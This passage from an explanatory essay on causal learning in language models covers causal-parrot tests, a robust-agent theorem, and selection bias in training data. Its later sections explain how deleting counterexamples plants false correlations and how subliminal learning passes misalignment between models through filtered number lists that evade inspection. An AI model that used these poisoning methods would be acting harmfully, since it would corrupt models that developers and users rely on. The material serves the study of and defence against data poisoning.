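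In the training episodes, D never influenced E, either directly or through other variables, although the two could correlate because of a common cause. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E. An agent that relied only on the causal relationships in its training data would have ignored D. The trained agent experimented, discovered that D influenced E, and used this to earn close to the highest possible reward.

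Lampinen and colleagues tested whether any of four simpler rules could explain the agent's choices. The rules were to repeat the action that had given the highest value of the goal variable, to pick the action that had changed it most, and to pick the variable most strongly correlated with it, either with or without controlling for the other variables. The agent matched the best causal strategy clearly more often than it matched any of these rules. It no longer succeeded when it could only observe at test time, so its success depended on running experiments.

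A second version had ten variables. Only five mattered in each episode, and the agent received a cue identifying them. The expert experimented only on those five. The agent learned to do the same for combinations of variables that had never occurred together in training.

These results show that passive learning can yield a causal method, but they depend on the expert in these episodes having no information beyond what its recorded experiments revealed. Ordinary text often fails to meet this condition because writers leave out things they know, as when a diarist doesn't mention the weather. Lampinen and colleagues discuss theoretical work by Ortega and colleagues, who show that a learner can't in general imitate an expert from demonstrations alone if a confounder affects what the expert does. The artificial world avoids this problem because the record includes all the information the expert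 acts on.

### Explanations as a tie-breaker

Text contains explanations as well as descriptions of events, and an explanation can identify the cause when the events alone fit several. Lampinen and colleagues rewarded an agent for picking up the odd one out from a group of objects. In training, this object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agent couldn't learn from the rewards alone which of the three mattered. The same ambiguity arises when two features predict a label equally well.

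During training, some agents also had to predict a short explanation in words, such as one that mentioned only the object's unique shape. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape almost always chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture almost always chose by texture. The explanations contained nothing that would have improved the agents' choices during training, but they determined which feature the agents chose by when the unique features belonged to different objects.

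This is the paper's most encouraging finding for the larger dispute. It is direct evidence against the view that words about causes do not affect behaviour, at least when the words accompany the behaviour throughout training. It is also uncomfortable, because the explanations worked whichever feature they named, so whoever writes them chooses what the agent will do.

Lampinen and colleagues gave a version of this game, in words, to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples in which two of the three features, say colour and shape, mattered. The model then had to experiment and choose in a new episode where the third, texture, mattered. It succeeded when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they included neither.

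The test is modest because it offered few options and the researchers had picked the example prompts by how well they worked on the two familiar features. Chinchilla also already knew a good deal about colours, shapes and textures. Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning is usually better than passive learning and that confounding remains a problem for both. The test still rules out the strong claim that next-word prediction can never produce a usable method for finding causes.

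### Causal parrots

In a 2023 paper, Willig, Zečević and other researchers called language models "causal parrots". They argued that text contains descriptions of causal relationships, and that a model learns correlations among those descriptions. A model can correctly answer whether altitude affects temperature because people have written the answer down. In a line that Lampinen and colleagues quote, they wrote that such models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". On this view, nobody should expect the models to generalise beyond that knowledge.

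The first half of this claim is hard to dispute. A correct answer to a well-known causal question is no evidence of causal reasoning, because the answer is in the corpus. The second half is an empirical prediction, and the held-out influence of D on E is a counterexample for at least one passively trained network. The prediction was more accurate for language models of that time.

In 2023 Jin and colleagues published Corr2Cause, a test that can't be answered from general knowledge because its variables have no meaning. The model is told which variables correlate and judges a causal claim about them. Given the right assumptions, correlations can sometimes show which variable is the cause. For example, suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. If there are no hidden variables and no influences cancel out, A and B must both be causes of C. If C were instead a link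 in a causal chain between A and B, or the cause of both, A and B would correlate too.

The dataset has more than 200,000 such problems. The seventeen language models that Jin and colleagues tested scored close to chance. Fine-tuning improved their scores a great deal. But the fine-tuned models failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the text, which suggests they had learned shortcuts in the wording rather than the method.

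In *Investigating Causal Understanding in LLMs*, Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler (2022) had already found something similar with everyday causal questions. Models did worse when the form of a question suggested a different answer from its content, so their answers depended on presentation as well as facts.

All of these scores are out of date. The models date from 2023 or earlier, before developers trained models to reason at length and rewarded them for correct answers. Such training is well suited to problems like the one with A, B and C. The old failures are still a useful warning about method, because a high score on causal questions shows causal reasoning only if the questions are new and the score stays high when they are reworded.

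### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that copes well with a wide range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their proof starts from what the agent can do and assumes nothing about how it was trained.

The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision on partial information. As an example, take a program that decides each morning whether a fishing boat goes out. Air pressure affects both the weather and a barometer on the quay:

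barometer ← air pressure → storm

The program's utility is 1 for a trip in calm weather, −3 for a trip in a storm and 0 for staying in harbour. Storms come on 10% of mornings, but on 80% of the mornings when the barometer is low. The program's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on the information it has. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy in the same circumstances.

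Richens and Everitt require the regret to stay below some bound δ, both in normal conditions and after every shift σ in a large set:

expected utility under σ ≥ best achievable expected utility under σ − δ

The shifts are local interventions, which means that each one changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. For example, an intervention might fix the barometer at "low", add five units to every reading, or swap high and low. The set also includes random mixtures of such changes, and it covers every variable in the environment, including those the agent can't see. The agent is told which shift has taken place but can't retrain. Knowing the shift makes its task easier than in real life, which strengthens the theorem, because the harder task also requires everything the easier one does.

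#### Reading the model off the decisions

Suppose somebody fixes the barometer at low, and let s be the probability of a storm after this. The barometer doesn't cause storms, so the true value of s is the usual 0.1. Going out is worth (1 − s) − 3s = 1 − 4s on average, which is 0.6, so the boat should sail. A program that treated the barometer as a cause would set s to 0.8 and keep the boat in, with a regret of 0.6.

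One decision reveals only whether the program acts as if s were below 0.25. To get an exact figure, Richens and Everitt mix two interventions. With probability q somebody fixes the barometer at low, and otherwise somebody makes a storm certain. The program knows q but not which of the two happened. The value of going out is now

q(1 − 4s) − 3(1 − q)

If q is small the boat should stay in, and if q is close to 1 it should sail. The best decision changes where the expression is zero, at

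q = 3 / (4(1 − s))

An observer who tries many values of q and finds that the program switches at 0.83 can solve for s and get 0.1. The observer then repeats this with the barometer fixed at high. If s is the same, the program's decisions contain the information that barometers don't affect storms.

The full proof repeats this step. It begins with the variables that directly affect the utility, uses the results to find the probabilities one step further back, and continues until it has covered everything upstream. If the agent's policies are optimal under all the shifts, the observer recovers the exact causal graph and all its probabilities.

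Real agents aren't optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version of the result. In the example, a program with regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between q = 0.81 and q = 0.86, and the observer would estimate s to be between 0.07 and 0.13. For small δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing from the graph. Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low under shifts.

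Each choice between sailing and staying in reveals very little. Surprisingly, an observer who sees enough of these choices under enough different conditions can infer how the whole environment works, including parts that the agent never sees.

#### The assumptions

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the relevant part of the environment, just as sending out a boat doesn't change the weather and labelling a review doesn't change the review. It also assumes that the best choice depends on the environment, since an agent for which one choice is always best doesn't need to know anything about it. The observer has to know the utility function, and the list of variables has to include every common cause.

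Exceptions remain even then, but only when the environment's parameters are finely tuned. If a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average, no decision depends on it, so the observer can't detect it. An environment drawn at random has zero probability of being such an exception.

The most demanding assumption is the range of shifts. The proof requires the program to have a good policy even for shifts that nobody can bring about, such as deliberately causing a storm. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal part of the causal model, though they don't prove how much.

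*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the restriction on the agent's influence. It covers mediation, in which the agent's action changes its environment, as when a factory robot moves and transforms parts. The paper proves that an agent that adapts to shifts must have learned the causal model in this case too, and it gives an algorithm for extracting the model from optimal policies. It also applies the results to sequences of decisions and to settings with several agents, where under some conditions one robust agent is enough to recover the full model and work out the best policies for the others. This brings the theory much closer to how people now use language models, which run code, send messages and edit files.

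Other kinds of competence require less causal knowledge. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that can pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment must have learned how its actions lead from one state to the next. It does not need to know how variables within the same state affect each other. A program that could carry out any errand in the harbour would have to know what happens when it sends out a boat, but not whether the barometer affects the weather or the reverse. Performing well on many tasks is therefore weaker evidence of causal knowledge than continuing to perform well when the environment changes.

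### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that robustness implies causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that any language model is robust. Someone who cites it as proof that large models understand causes is assuming that those models are robust, which still needs to be proved. Richens and Everitt state explicitly that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that if the training data doesn't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and won't generalise.

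The contrapositive of the theorem supports the older argument about hidden confounders. Suppose a classifier learns from pairs of texts and labels that fit two explanations equally well, one in which the writer's opinion produced the words and one in which a reader chose the label based on the words. Richens and Everitt show that no learning algorithm can then guarantee low regret under shifts in both the texts and the labels, because such a guarantee would amount to identifying the direction of causation. Unlabelled texts from the changed environments could in principle identify that direction, since a shift in opinions changes the words only if opinions cause them.

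Richens and Everitt list selection bias among the changes that interventions don't naturally represent. Throwing away half of the logbook changes only the record, while an intervention such as fixing a barometer changes the world. The theorem's guarantee covers interventions but largely leaves out selection, a gap that matters particularly for selected training data.

In the proof, "learned" means that an observer could calculate the causal model from the agent's decisions under all the shifts. The program in the harbour might have no internal part that resembles a causal graph, and it doesn't have to be able to explain its decisions.

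### Stating a cause and relying on it

A model can state a causal fact without relying on it in other tasks. The reverse is also possible, as with the harbour program, which relies on a causal fact it cannot state, but the first problem is more of a worry with language models. For example, a model asked whether shorts make people buy ice cream may clearly explain that the weather is a confounder. Given a spreadsheet of sales and clothing and asked how to raise revenue, the same model might recommend giving away shorts. Next-token training does not prevent this, because textbooks and marketing reports are different contexts and the model fits both.

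The tests in the parrot debate mostly measure what models say, whereas the theorem is about decisions, which explains some of the misunderstanding between the two sides. Good answers to causal questions don't refute the claim that models are causally confused, and a confused decision doesn't prove that a model lacks causal knowledge.

Researchers can test whether a network relies on something it represents by changing the representation and checking how the output changes. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues did this with a small GPT model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had never been shown a board, but its internal activity contained a record of which squares were occupied and by whom. When the researchers altered that record, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the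 training distribution. So the model was relying on a representation of what produces the moves, which it had learned from passive data. However, Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves completely determines the board, which leaves no hidden confounder.

Researchers can instead vary the information they give an agent. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that predict from observed sequences of events with agents that also have a causal graph, either the true one or one recovered from the results of interventions. The comparison can separate two kinds of failure. If the true graph improves an agent's decisions and the recovered one doesn't, the agent has trouble finding causes. If even the true graph makes no difference, the agent isn't relying on the causal facts it was given.

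A language model fresh from pretraining has most likely learned a mixture of correlations and causal explanations. Its corpus contains diaries in which wearing shorts predicts eating ice cream, and textbooks that explain why giving away shorts won't sell ice cream. The model has to fit both to predict text well. When a shopkeeper asks it a question, its answer will depend on which kind of text the question resembles, and therefore on what people chose to include in the training data.

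## How selecting true examples creates a false regularity

Anyone who controls a training set can change what a model learns just by leaving texts out. Simple arithmetic shows which kinds of selection are harmless and which create a correlation between two unrelated things.

### The selection formula

Let P(x, y) be the probability of drawing input x with outcome y from the full pool of examples. Let s(x, y) be the probability that the selector, meaning the person or process that decides what enters the dataset, keeps such an example. The learner then sees the distribution

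Q(x, y) = s(x, y) × P(x, y) / K

where K is the share of the whole pool that the selector keeps. Empirical risk minimisation on the selected examples fits the model to Q, although its users usually want it to be accurate on P. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) warns that ignoring this difference can badly damage the result.

For a model that predicts y from x, the important quantity is

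Q(y | x) = s(x, y) × P(y | x) / (sum over all outcomes y′ of s(x, y′) × P(y′ | x))

If s depends only on x, it is the same in every term and cancels, so Q(y | x) equals P(y | x). For example, if someone throws away 90% of the diary entries that mention shorts, the probability of ice cream in the remaining ones is still 0.77. If none of those entries remain, the probability can't be calculated from the diary. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) explains that this kind of selection produces covariate shift.

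If s also depends on y, it doesn't cancel. With two outcomes the effect is easiest to see in odds:

odds of "yes" after selection = odds before × s(x, yes) / s(x, no)

A selector who keeps every "yes" and half of every "no" therefore doubles the odds.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, prove that a learner can recover P(y | x) from selected data alone only if selection is independent of y once x is known. Otherwise no method can recover it, however much data the learner collects. Their proof compares two populations. In the first, positive and negative outcomes are equally likely whatever the input, and the selector keeps positive cases with probability α and negative ones with probability β. In the second, there is no selection, and the true probability of a positive outcome is α / (α + β). With α = 1 and β = 0.5,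 two thirds of the outcomes the learner sees are positive in both populations.

### A thousand restaurant reviews

Suppose a website has 1,000 restaurant reviews, 250 in each combination of positive or negative and mentioning the ambience or not. Ambience carries no information about the verdict. A selector wants a model to associate it with praise, so the counterexamples are the 250 negative reviews that mention ambience and the 250 positive ones that don't. The selector deletes some share of both groups at random:

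| Counterexamples deleted | Reviews left | P(positive given ambience) | P(positive given no ambience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| half | 750 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 550 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| all | 500 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the selector deletes half of the negative reviews that mention ambience, for example, 250 positive and 125 negative ones remain, so the positive share is 250 / 375, or 0.67. Gardner and colleagues describe a careless collector who discards half of the negative sentences that contain "amazing", which produces the same figure.

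Every remaining review is genuine, so nobody would find anything wrong by reading them one at a time. The totals look normal too, because the selector deleted equally from both groups of counterexamples. In every row, half of the reviews are positive and half mention ambience. The fault shows only when someone looks at the two properties together. With half of the counterexamples gone, Gardner and colleagues' test for biased words gives a z of about 6.5 for ambience, far too large to be chance. But the test can't show whether someone deleted reviews or whether restaurants with a pleasant atmosphere really do serve better meals.

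A language model, however, reads the whole review, which is usually enough to tell whether the writer was satisfied. When it is, deleting reviews by topic and verdict amounts to deleting them by their text. For every remaining review, the probability that it is positive given its full wording is therefore unchanged. The deletion changes only the probability that a review is positive given that it mentions ambience.

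Filtering the data removes the penalty for adopting the false link, but doesn't force a model to adopt it. A model that answers "positive" whenever a review mentions ambience, and "negative" otherwise, is right 50% of the time on the full pool, 67% of the time when half of the counterexamples are removed, and 100% of the time when all of them are. At that point the shortcut fits the training data as well as careful reading does, and which one the model learns depends on how easily it can extract each.

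### Dependence from a common effect

The same arithmetic can produce a correlation even when nobody selects the examples with a model in mind. Suppose there are 1,000 restaurants, 250 in each combination of good or bad food and view or no view. A guidebook lists every restaurant that has good food, a view or both. Half of the 500 listed restaurants with a view have good food, compared with all 250 without a view, which would not otherwise be listed. A reader of the guide could reasonably conclude that a view is a bad sign for the food, although neither affects the other.

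Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson. In a causal graph, the listing is a collider, a variable that two arrows point into:

good food → listed ← view

Leaving out a confounder creates a correlation, and so does looking only at cases where a collider has a particular value. Anyone who works from the guidebook selects on a collider without noticing, because every entry is listed. In the website example, the collider is being in the dataset, and the selector can make the link positive or negative by choosing which combinations to delete.

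Two independent variables stay independent after selection if s(x, y) is a product of one factor that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. If the guidebook dropped half of all restaurants with bad food, regardless of view, two thirds of the listed restaurants with a view would have good food, and so would two thirds of those without one. That share would be too high for the city as a whole, but having a view would not help predict whether the food is good.

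*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) tests BERT and RoBERTa for Berkson dependence. About half of all teenagers in 1850 were girls, but few women at that time had the resources and standing that lead to a Wikipedia biography. Among people with biographies, gender and date of birth are therefore related. McMilin gave the models sentences with the pronoun blanked out, such as one about somebody who was a teenager in 1953, and varied the year from 1801 to 2011. The probability of a female pronoun rose with the year, with a correlation above 0.75 in both models.

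A comparison with names of Reddit forums supports this explanation. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT's did not. The link between a forum's share of female commenters and the predicted pronoun was five to ten times weaker in BERT than in RoBERTa. The evidence is only suggestive, because McMilin assumed the causal graph rather than testing it, and many forum names refer to topics that aren't gender-neutral.

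### The filtered reviews in practice

Several recent experiments have used a real version of the website example. They draw on *CEBaB* (2022), a dataset of short restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable, some of them edited. Human annotators marked whether each text mentions food, service, noise or ambience, and gave it an overall score, which the experiments below record as 0 to 4. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), annotators produced the collection of 15,089 texts by editing 2,299 original reviews, for instance turning a complaint about the food into praise. The experimenters then selected from this collection without altering anything further.

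The design comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. They deleted every text that mentioned a chosen topic and had a score of 2 or less, and kept all texts without the topic. Then they fine-tuned two models on the full and the filtered data. To measure reliance on the topic, they calculated how much more accurate a model was on positive reviews when the topic was present than when it was absent, and subtracted the same difference for negative reviews. A model that ignores the topic scores about 0, and one that treats it as a sign of praise scores above 0.

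| Model and topic | Reliance, full data | Reliance, filtered data | Accuracy on topic, full data | Accuracy on topic, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, ambience | −0.9 | 7.0 | 75.7% | 66.0% |
| DistilBERT, food | −0.7 | 14.9 | 74.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, ambience | 0.4 | 1.4 | 75.6% | 73.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, food | 3.0 | 3.7 | 75.6% | 65.1% |

DistilBERT, a small model derived from BERT, clearly learned the planted link. Llama 2, which is about a hundred times larger, hardly did. Its accuracy fell by ten points on food reviews, but it fell by twelve on reviews that don't mention food, more likely because filtering left it with less to learn from. Larger models may resist this kind of selection better, but the training method may also explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues retrained all of DistilBERT's parameters but trained only a small added set for Llama 2.

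*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) used a milder version of this selection, removing reviews until mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the outcome. In the balanced example of 1,000 reviews, this would mean deleting about 84% of the counterexamples.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) deleted both groups of counterexamples, as in the last row of the table of 1,000 reviews. Every remaining review that mentioned ambience had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. They made this link easy to find by adding to each prompt a list of the topics the review mentioned. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on this data and tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern, where it was much less accurate than a model trained on data without the link. They were testing inoculation prompting, which means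 asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model doesn't adopt it generally.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, repeated the two-sided filter experiment with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The filter left 4,038 examples, and they used half of these for this stage of training. They then tested the models on 4,279 counterexamples. The filtered examples and counterexamples were nearly equal in number, so the unfiltered pool contained almost no correlation. On average, the fine-tuned models followed the false pattern on 40% of the counterexamples.

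The 40% average is raised by Africa and Mani's decision to leave out training runs in which the behaviour failed to appear. They also give no rate for models trained on unfiltered reviews, and those models would make some of the same mistakes by misjudging lukewarm reviews. Even taken at face value, 40% means that the models followed the review's content more often than the shortcut, although the shortcut had always been right in training. Deleting every counterexample makes a shortcut available but does not by itself determine how far a model relies on it.

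### Would a learner that understands causes be immune?

Whether good causal knowledge protects a model from such false regularities depends on what the selector exploits.

A learner can resist this selection if it already knows that a reviewer's satisfaction determines both the score and the choice of words, and that mentioning the ambience doesn't make anybody more satisfied. It can notice that ambience and praise always go together in the 500 filtered reviews and still judge the next review by its content. It does no worse in training, because the content matches the score in every remaining example. But it must have got its knowledge from somewhere else, since the filtered reviews fit the false link between ambience and praise equally well. It also has no complaints about ambience to learn from, so it may judge them poorly.

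Causal knowledge helps much less when the learner is trying to find out what causes what. Suppose a clinic randomly assigns 200 patients to a drug and 200 to a placebo. The drug has no effect, and half of each group recovers. Somebody then publishes case reports on every patient who recovered on the drug and every patient who stayed ill on the placebo, but on only half of those who stayed ill on the drug and half of those who recovered on the placebo. In the published reports, 67% of patients on the drug recover, compared with 33% on the placebo, because publication is a common effect of treatment and outcome.

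A learner that knows about confounding will see that a coin toss decided who got the drug, and wrongly conclude that the drug doubles the rate of recovery. Randomisation rules out confounding, but it doesn't prevent the selection bias that arises when the treatment and the outcome both influence whether anyone reads about the case. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that experiments can't remove this bias, and that researchers can rarely detect it from the data.

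This is a serious problem for models that learn from text, because a selector can filter reports of experiments just as it can filter other text. A model will be misled unless it accounts for how the reports reached it.

The selector can also filter explanations of what causes a correlation. Suppose a corpus contains ninety articles explaining that hot weather increases ice cream sales and ten claiming that wearing shorts stimulates the appetite. If the selector removes the ninety, a learner that gets its causal knowledge from text will learn the wrong mechanism and then apply it correctly. A learner that only matched patterns might do less harm, since it wouldn't extend the error to new cases so consistently. The ten remaining articles are genuine, in that people wrote and believed them, but their claim is false. To resist the error, the learner would need a source that the selector doesn't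 control, such as its own experiment.

Causal understanding is therefore a defence against the first of these tactics, which is the one the restaurant-review experiments tested. Knowledge about the selector is what helps against the other two.

### Modelling the selector

If the learner knows s, and s is never zero, it can undo the selection by giving each example a weight of 1 / s(x, y). For example, if it knows that the website deleted half of the counterexamples, it can count each remaining one twice. The 125 negative reviews that mention ambience then count as 250, and the probability of praise returns to 0.5. If the website deleted all of the counterexamples, this correction fails because there are none left to weight. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) therefore assumes in its model of selection that every object has a positive chance of entering the sample.

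In practice the learner seldom knows s. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a study of a job training programme in which people with higher earnings are more likely to report them. Nobody can say how much more likely. They show that outside data can sometimes take the place of this knowledge. Suppose a third variable c accounts for the selection, so that once x and c are known, selection is independent of y. If the learner also knows how common each value of c is in the whole population for a given x, then

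P(y | x) = sum over c of P(y | x, c, selected) × P(c | x)

Suppose that half of the reviews mentioning ambience are of expensive restaurants and half are of cheap ones, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are positive. Overall, 50% of these reviews are positive. If a website drops three quarters of the reviews of cheap restaurants, whatever their verdict, the positive share rises to 68%. A learner that has the price of each restaurant and the true half-and-half split can recover the original share by calculating 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

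In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction for selection in data such as wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. The first step uses data on everyone, employed or not, to estimate each person's chance of being employed. Someone who has a job despite a low estimated chance probably has some unrecorded advantage, which may also raise their wage. The second step therefore adds a term to the wage equation for the average size of this hidden advantage, which is about 0.8 standard deviations for people with a 50% chance of being employed and 0.2 for those with a 90% chance.

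Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the method depends on the relationships being linear and the hidden factors following a normal distribution. It also needs some information about the people missing from the sample, but the developer of a language model rarely has the texts that somebody else left out.

Heckman's method treats selection as a fixed process. If the selector has an aim, the learner can reason about that aim instead. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives the classic argument. For example, sellers might have goods whose quality ranges from 1 to 10, with each whole number equally common, and each seller can show a certificate of quality or stay silent. If buyers assumed that silent sellers had average goods, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would show the certificate. The silent sellers would then average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would show theirs,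 and so on until only sellers with a 1 had any reason to stay silent. Buyers who expect this assume that a silent seller's goods are a 1, so sellers gain nothing by hiding information.

By the same argument, a learner who knows that the website had 500 texts mentioning ambience and released only 250, all positive, should assume that the other 250 were complaints, which gives the correct 0.5. The argument requires that buyers know the information exists, that they know which way the seller wants to push them, that nobody can forge a certificate, and that showing one costs little. The first condition usually fails for web text, because a learner can't tell a missing page from one that nobody wrote.

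*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studies a reader who knows that a selector has chosen the data. Suppose two inspectors score a restaurant, each score equals the restaurant's true quality plus random noise, and the restaurant publishes only the higher one. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the published score is 0.56 too high on average. A naive reader overrates the restaurant by that amount. An informed reader subtracts it and gets a more accurate estimate than a single score chosen at random would give, because the higher of two normal scores varies less (standard deviation 0.83).

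This benefit depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise has a long upper tail, as in an exponential distribution, the higher of two scores varies more than a single score, and selection leaves even the informed reader worse off. The reader also has to know how many scores the restaurant chose from. All of these remedies make up for not knowing the data by assuming something about the selector, so they require someone who knows enough to make that assumption.

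### Accident, strategy and fabrication

The same formula applies whether or not anyone meant to mislead, but intent affects how long a correction keeps working. Accidental bias is common. Zhou and colleagues found that DistilBERT relied heavily on mentions of style when trained on an ordinary set of shoe reviews, with a score of 11.6 before any filtering. Wikipedia's editors also didn't intend to teach language models to associate teenagers in 1850 with boys. Accidental bias doesn't adapt to attempts to correct it, so a correction that works this year has a fair chance of working next year.

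A strategic selector picks s for its effect on the learner and can change s. It can keep the totals balanced, as in the website example, to pass a simple check. If the learner starts to reweight one topic, the selector can switch to another.

Fabrication means adding examples that never came from the pool. If a share ε of the training data is fabricated and has the distribution F, the learner sees

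(1 − ε) × Q(x, y) + ε × F(x, y)

F can be anything, including nonsense words and claims that nobody ever made, but a selector can only choose from examples already in the pool. Where P(x, y) is zero, s(x, y) × P(x, y) is also zero, so a selector can't produce a complaint about ambience if no customer wrote one, or make a model respond to a code word that never occurs in the pool.

Selection also shrinks the dataset. If only 10 of 1,000 reviews that mention ambience are positive, a selector who wants two thirds to be positive can keep only 5 of the 990 negative ones, which leaves 15 reviews. The selector can't remove counterexamples from other people's datasets, which the model may also train on.

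These limits apply to the dataset, but the trained model's behaviour can go further than any example in it. This happens in logit-linear selection, where each chosen example has only a tiny effect on its own.

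## Choosing examples whose small effects add up

The filtered restaurant reviews contained a false link between ambience and praise, which anyone could find by counting how often the two appeared together. Training data can also change a behaviour that has nothing to do with the data's visible content, which is called a subliminal effect. Researchers first produced such effects with text written by another model, and later just by selecting from existing examples.

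### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on output unrelated to that trait. They give one copy of a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, either by fine-tuning or with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The teacher then continues lists of random-looking numbers, and a filter discards every answer that doesn't match a strict format. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.

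When asked about its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than the original model did, and more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Results were similar for other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step mathematics solutions instead of number lists.

Harmful traits passed from teacher to student too. After fine-tuning on insecure code, one teacher had become misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers to all kinds of questions. Students trained on its numbers also became misaligned, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. So did students trained on the teacher's mathematical reasoning, although the researchers had kept only correct and harmless solutions. They read many of the examples and prompted other models to find the trait in them, but neither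 method detected it reliably.

In an independent replication, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. They then asked it each of 50 questions 100 times. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the model's usual system prompt. They found no effect with dolphins, and none with Llama 3.1, a model from Meta.

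Models that process images also show the effect, though less strongly. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a student model chose pandas in 40.4% of cases after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored pandas, compared with 30.5% for a control. The gain was under six percentage points for lions and dolphins.

### Why the two models must be related

Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. The effect also failed to appear between most pairs of OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, and Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved intermediate state of a network. The failures suggest that the lists contain patterns specific to one network rather than a hidden meaning that any model could pick up.

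Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about this. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in parameters into changes in output. The outputs then differ by about Jδ, and a training step that reduces the squared error moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap of this step with δ is

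δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on number lists therefore pushes the student's parameters partly in the direction that made the teacher love owls. With a different starting point, there is no small δ and the argument fails.

They showed the same thing with a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student learned from a teacher to classify digits without seeing any digits or the teacher's outputs for the ten digit classes.

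The theorem doesn't show how large the effect is. It also applies most directly when the student can copy the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, but a student trained on number lists gets only the tokens the teacher sampled.

### Competing explanations

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to a small set of divergence tokens. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would write the same digit at most positions in a list, and the data favours one trait over the other only at the few positions where their digits would differ. Excluding these tokens from training removed most of the effect. The researchers also found that the early layers of the network matter most, and that fine-tuning just one of them can be enough to produce the effect. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it.

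Nief and colleagues attribute the transfer to the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the model's weights and adding a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions it can use. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and vanished when they retrained all the weights.

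They also found that the student has to see the same system prompt in testing as in training. The table gives the highest share of answers that mentioned wolves at any rank they tried:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| ChatGPT's | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

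Each row peaks where the two prompts match. In further tests with cats and eagles, switching the correction on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the effect. Switching it on everywhere else removed nearly all of the effect. The student had apparently learned to produce the teacher's numbers by reacting to a word present in every training example, and its preference for cats was part of that reaction.

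Later experiments on the same model contradicted the claim about rank. When each rank had its own learning rate (the size of each training step), the effect appeared at every rank and with full retraining. High ranks and full retraining needed much more data, in some cases hundreds of thousands of lists. Variety mattered more than repetition, as forty passes over 10,000 lists had a weaker effect than two passes over 25,800 different ones. This fits the divergence-token account, because only new lists add new divergence tokens.

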